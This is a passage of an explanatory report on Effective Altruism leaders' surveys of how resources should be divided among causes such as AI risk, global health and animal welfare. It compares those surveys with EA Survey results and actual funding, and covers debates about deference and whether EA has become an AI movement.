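Critics of the Leaders Forum surveys often pointed to the EA Survey, in which global poverty had much more support. Todd replied in the May 2020 post that anyone can fill in the EA Survey, so it was unclear why its results should set the movement's priorities. Todd looked instead at its most engaged respondents. Respondents to the 2019 EA Survey rated their own engagement from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning heavy involvement, such as helping to lead a local group or working at an EA organisation. About 450 of the 2,100 who answered this question chose 5. Todd guessed that 40% of highly engaged people had taken the survey, which implies roughly 1,000 people at this level.

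Of those who chose 5, 48% named a longtermist cause as their top cause, 28% named meta work and 24% named a near-term cause. The leaders had allocated 54%, 20% and 24% to these categories, respectively. Including people who chose 4 lowered the longtermist share to 43% and raised the near-term share to 33%. Among those who chose 3, the most popular causes were global poverty (29.8%) and climate change (19.5%). Todd concluded that the leaders matched the most engaged one or two thousand people pretty well, and that the real divide was between this core and everyone newer or less involved. It would therefore be reasonable to design things like EA Global, the movement's main conference series, around the core's priorities.

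As Todd acknowledged, the two surveys measured different things. The leaders divided up resources, while the EA Survey respondents picked a single top cause. If everyone in a group wanted 40% of resources to go to AI and no more than 20% to any other cause, AI would get 40% in an allocation survey and 100% in a top-cause survey.

Rethink Priorities later asked the wider community an allocation question in a supplementary EA Survey, which ran from December 2023 to January 2024. About 600 people took part, though not all answered every question. Rethink Priorities estimated that 37% of people would give AI their largest or joint-largest share, but AI's average share was 23.2%. About half would give global health their largest or joint-largest share, and its average share was 29.7%. The percentage of people who put a cause first can therefore be well above the average share they would give it,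 so the close match Todd found might have disappeared if both groups had answered the same question.

The supplementary survey also allows a better comparison with the leaders, who had answered their own allocation question about four months earlier. Neither list included meta work.

| Cause | Leaders, August 2023 | EA Survey supplement, December 2023 to January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 46.6% | 23.2% |
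| Other existential risks | 19% | 16% |
| Global health, or humans in the near term | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Animals | 12.1% | 23.8% |
| Long-run future by other means | 8.8% | not offered |
| Other | not offered | 7.3% |

The leaders gave AI twice as much as the supplement's respondents did. Each survey offered six options, but the table merges two of the leaders' (pandemics and other existential risks) and two of the supplement's (farmed and wild animals). Only one option in each survey was for AI, so differences between the lists are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Highly engaged respondents gave AI somewhat more than other respondents did, but Rethink Priorities found that their results did not differ dramatically from the overall ones. The 2023 leaders therefore do not seem to have represented even highly engaged respondents' views on AI.

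The 2024 surveys fit Todd's argument better. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, AI risks and global health tied as the highest-rated causes, with 35% and 30% of respondents calling them a top priority. Respondents also divided resources among broad areas similar to those in that year's forum survey. Highly engaged people, who rated their engagement 4 or 5, gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, compared with 45.2% among the leaders and 29.7% among the less engaged. For near-term causes focused on humans, the leaders gave 22.6%, the highly engaged 29.6% and the less engaged 45.8%. In both areas, the larger gap was between the highly engaged and the less engaged, which matches Todd's distinction between the core and the periphery. Small differences mean little, though, because the whole-sample averages in Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, given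 to one decimal place, add up to about 106%.

Several readers of Todd's 2020 post also suggested that people who doubted longtermism might have left as it came to dominate the community, or might have kept giving and working as before while feeling less a part of it. The remaining core would then agree with the leaders because those who disagreed were no longer in it. One reader added that if the leaders had changed the community's priorities, this was a reason for remorse rather than celebration.

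One commenter knew many more people who had come to accept longtermism than people who had left the community because of it, but was not sure the same was true across the community. David Moss of Rethink Priorities had some evidence that it was. Many respondents reported switching to longtermist causes, especially AI, and the views of EA Forum members had been fairly stable since 2017. Moss thought Forum membership was a safer measure than self-rated engagement, because the Forum still covered a range of causes. But the comparable data began only in 2017, and Moss thought it quite possible that people had been leaving before then.

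It is also hard to tell who has changed their mind. The reader who first raised the objection might have looked like a convert to outsiders, but said they were "pretty agnostic" and had put the community's preferences first. Another had cared about the long-run future since about 2009 but hadn't known how to act on it, so they would have seemed to convert later than they did.

The supplementary survey gives the objection some indirect support. Almost a third of respondents (31.5%) thought they probably would not have got involved if EA had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time, and EA's choice of causes probably also affects whether people stay.

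### Should spending move towards the leaders' ideal?

In the 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd used the leaders' average as a guide to how the movement ought to divide its resources. Todd estimated funding in 2019 using Open Philanthropy's grants, GiveWell's reports and guesses about other donors, and estimated how people were divided among causes using what the most engaged EA Survey respondents said they worked on. To combine the two, Todd valued labour at $100,000 a year, but warned that this could be wrong by a factor of ten.

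| Cause | Funding, 2019 | Engaged people, 2019 | Combined | Leaders' ideal, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 18% | 13% | 28% |
| Global health or poverty | 44% | 6% | 30% | 9% |
| Meta work | 6% | 37% | 17% | 23% |
| Animal welfare | 13% | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 4% | 8% | 9% |

AI's 13% consists of $40 million in funding and $43 million in labour, out of a total of $652 million. One reader thought a year of labour was worth closer to $400,000, which would make meta work over-resourced instead of under-resourced. The conclusion about AI holds whatever a year of work is worth, because AI's combined share has to fall between its shares of the money and the people, and the higher of those, 18%, is far below 28%.

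Todd concluded that both the leaders and EA Forum members wanted significantly more resources for AI, although the largest proportional gap was in broad longtermist work, which received 1% against an ideal of 9%. Global health looked the most over-resourced. Todd did not want to cut it, partly because GiveWell's donors would not fund the other causes anyway, and hoped instead that the other causes would grow. On Todd's figures, AI would have needed about $138 million more a year to reach 28% without cuts elsewhere. Todd advised people who could work on either global health or an under-resourced cause, and were unsure which suited them better, to "default away from global health". But Todd gave these gaps a minor role in career decisions, behind considerations such as personal fit.

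Another reader pointed out that global health already has a huge workforce outside EA, so an extra person from EA is easier to replace there than in AI or biosecurity. Todd agreed. This is a good reason to divide money and people differently among causes, and it makes a single percentage for "resources" less useful as a target.

A reader who came to the article in 2024 objected to treating an ideal of more than 50% for longtermist causes as a target. The reader thought EA's leaders had lost much of the community's trust after FTX collapsed, and with it their claim to deference. The reader also found the target odd because it didn't match the movement's actual giving. Between 2020 and 2022, about two thirds of donations through Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, went to global health and animal welfare.

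The reader was right that a poll of leaders can't establish what the ideal is, but actual giving can't establish it either. Much of the money for global health comes from people who give through GiveWell and may have no view on AI. A large total can also reflect a cause's appeal to donors as much as anyone's judgement that it does the most good.

In January 2026 a fundraiser for animal charities made the same kind of comparison on the EA Forum, using the forum survey and the EA Survey to argue that the movement was underfunding animal advocacy by its own standards. One critic replied that someone allocating money needs judgement, a track record and depth of thought about causes, rather than status. The fundraiser agreed that leaders and survey respondents weren't necessarily the right people to decide, but suspected that the preferences of very rich donors also shaped the existing allocation.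 The fundraiser defended the surveys as "a useful proxy, albeit flawed". Another commenter suggested that big funders might be deliberately making up for what everyone else neglected, in which case a mismatch between the survey answers and actual funding would not be a mistake.

Spending has changed a good deal since Todd's estimate. According to Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, about 50% of the money moved in 2025 went to global health, 30% to global catastrophic risks, 10% to animal welfare and 5% to climate change. The share for catastrophic risks was about 20% a year earlier. These are rough figures for a network of more than 70 organisations, not all of which would call themselves part of EA.

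Moore groups AI with the other catastrophic risks, which together received 30% of the money. The 2024 leaders wanted 26.8% of financial resources to go to AI alone, which would be about nine tenths of that 30%. AI's true share was probably lower, but the shortfall must be much smaller than in 2019 unless AI received only a small part of the catastrophic risk money. Animal welfare received 10%, well short of the 23.8% that the leaders wanted for near-term causes focused on animals.

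Two organisations, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and GiveWell, account for about 80% of the money in the totals. Coefficient Giving put roughly half of its 2025 money into catastrophic risks and 35% into global health, while GiveWell put everything into global health. Moore estimates that without Coefficient Giving, the share for catastrophic risks falls to about 10%. Some smaller funders favour catastrophic risks. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for grants, puts 86% of the money under AI and 7% under biosecurity.

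*Historical EA funding data* (2025) shows how easily spending trends can be misread. It first concluded from public grant databases that EA funding had been falling since 2022 and that AI and other longtermist priorities were crowding out funding for global health. Readers then pointed out that the database for Open Philanthropy might be missing up to half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and that GiveWell expected to grant about $155 million more than estimated. The compiler added the missing data and withdrew some of the conclusions, including that overall funding had declined.

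A reader also suspected that AI had crowded out other longtermist causes. A quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants showed that funding for AI had grown and funding for the other causes had stayed about the same. The reader found this hard to reconcile with the fact that several well-known organisations working on other catastrophic risks had shrunk.

### Has EA become an AI movement?

Few people outside the EA movement seem to have used the figures. Nearly all the arguments that cite them are on the EA Forum or the 80,000 Hours website, and academic critics and journalists writing about EA's turn towards AI do not appear to use them.

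People in EA can use the figures to argue either that AI dominates the movement or that it doesn't. Someone who thinks it does can point out that AI came first in every allocation survey of the leaders and got nearly half of the total in 2023. Someone who disagrees can reply that AI's average share has never exceeded half, and that in 2024 the leaders gave slightly more to global health and farm animals together (30.4%) than to AI. They can also cite spending, as Todd did in 2021 when he wrote that with AI at 10% of funding, it didn't seem fair to say that it dominated EA. The reader who rejected the leaders' ideal in 2024 made a similar point, and was bemused that critics kept accusing EA of moving its money from bed nets to AI research.

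These claims are compatible, because a movement can spend most of its money on global health while its leaders and most engaged members care more about AI. The spending figures are good evidence against the claim that EA has abandoned the global poor, but they don't explain why a student who joins a local group might find that everyone wants to talk about AI. Todd's own table helps explain this, since in 2019 three times as many of the most engaged people worked on AI as on global poverty.

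Some community members wanted to be asked directly. The organisers of the 2023 forum opened a version of their survey to the community, but only 36 people answered, and they thought the results were probably unrepresentative. Several respondents wanted to keep EA and AI safety distinct. In May 2025, Aldred put the forum's polling questions to EA Forum readers in *Community Polls for the Community* (2025) and advised them to vote before looking at the leaders' answers. Most of the polls closed within two days because Aldred had set them up wrongly.

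The organisers do not appear to have published a survey from the 2025 forum, or any from 2026. The public record of the 2025 meeting is mainly memos that participants chose to post, such as Giving What We Can's *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (2025). William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of EA, wrote the memo most directly relevant to AI's place in the movement.

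*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) describes EA as at risk of being absorbed by AI safety, a field it helped to create. On university campuses, AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups. Some people who worked on AI saw EA as a legacy movement that could fade away, while others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill wanted EA to help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert. EA would keep its existing causes and also work on the welfare and character of AI systems and the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power.

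MacAskill also suggested that perhaps 30% or more of EA's teaching material should cover causes outside the usual list, and that about half of its online debate should be about the transition to AGI. He thought around 15% of people should work mainly on the newer causes for now, rising to 30% or more. He did not want everyone in EA to focus entirely on AI. These were one person's suggestions about teaching, debate and careers, so they can't be compared with the leaders' allocations.

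If people adopt this view, surveys like those of 2023 and 2024, whose AI options covered only existential risk or safety, will become harder to interpret. A respondent who wanted to move money from AI safety research to the welfare of AI systems could lower AI's published share while making EA more focused on AI than before.

One commenter thought MacAskill had focused too much on new ideas and too little on what EA was already achieving, such as the $310 million that GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill replied that EA is about doing the most good, and that choosing the wrong priorities would waste a meaningful part of its potential impact. Wei Dai worried that some of the new problems might be unsolvable in time without a long pause in AI development. Dai added that a movement built around solving them could give people a stake in their own solutions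 and make it harder to build agreement on a pause. MacAskill also favoured slowing down, but thought that even a short delay would be valuable and that plenty of useful work could be done without one.

A former student organiser from Chicago complained that members had no clear way to influence which causes the movement put first unless they had money or moved to San Francisco, Washington or Oxford, and that ordinary members could not cast even a token vote. This complaint was closer to the old disputes over the guest list. Publishing a survey of leaders lets members see what influential people think, but it doesn't give them a say in the movement's priorities.

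### The changing advice on deference

In the 2017 write-up for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said that donors who generally accepted the EA outlook should change their view of the causes "quite a bit" in response to the survey. Wiblin thought the group surveyed included many of the cleverest, best-informed and longest-involved people in the movement, and that people are generally too reluctant to update on the views of others. But Wiblin warned that the meeting had attracted many people who worked on building the community, and would have found the results more persuasive if they had come from a wider range of researchers with no tilt towards a particular cause.

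By 2024 the advice had almost reversed. Rethink Priorities cautioned readers against "uncritically placing too much weight on these results". Before the project began, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which helped pay for it, had identified a risk that readers would defer to the answers without asking whether they applied to their own situation. Several respondents said they might have answered differently with more than half an hour to think.

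A donor who planned to give 10% to AI and followed the 2017 advice to move halfway towards the leaders' average would have given 28% based on the 2023 survey and 18% based on the 2024 survey. Much of the difference between the two surveys may come from the wording and the guest list. Rethink Priorities recommended a more modest use of the results, as a way for outsiders to see how decision-makers at the core organisations were thinking.
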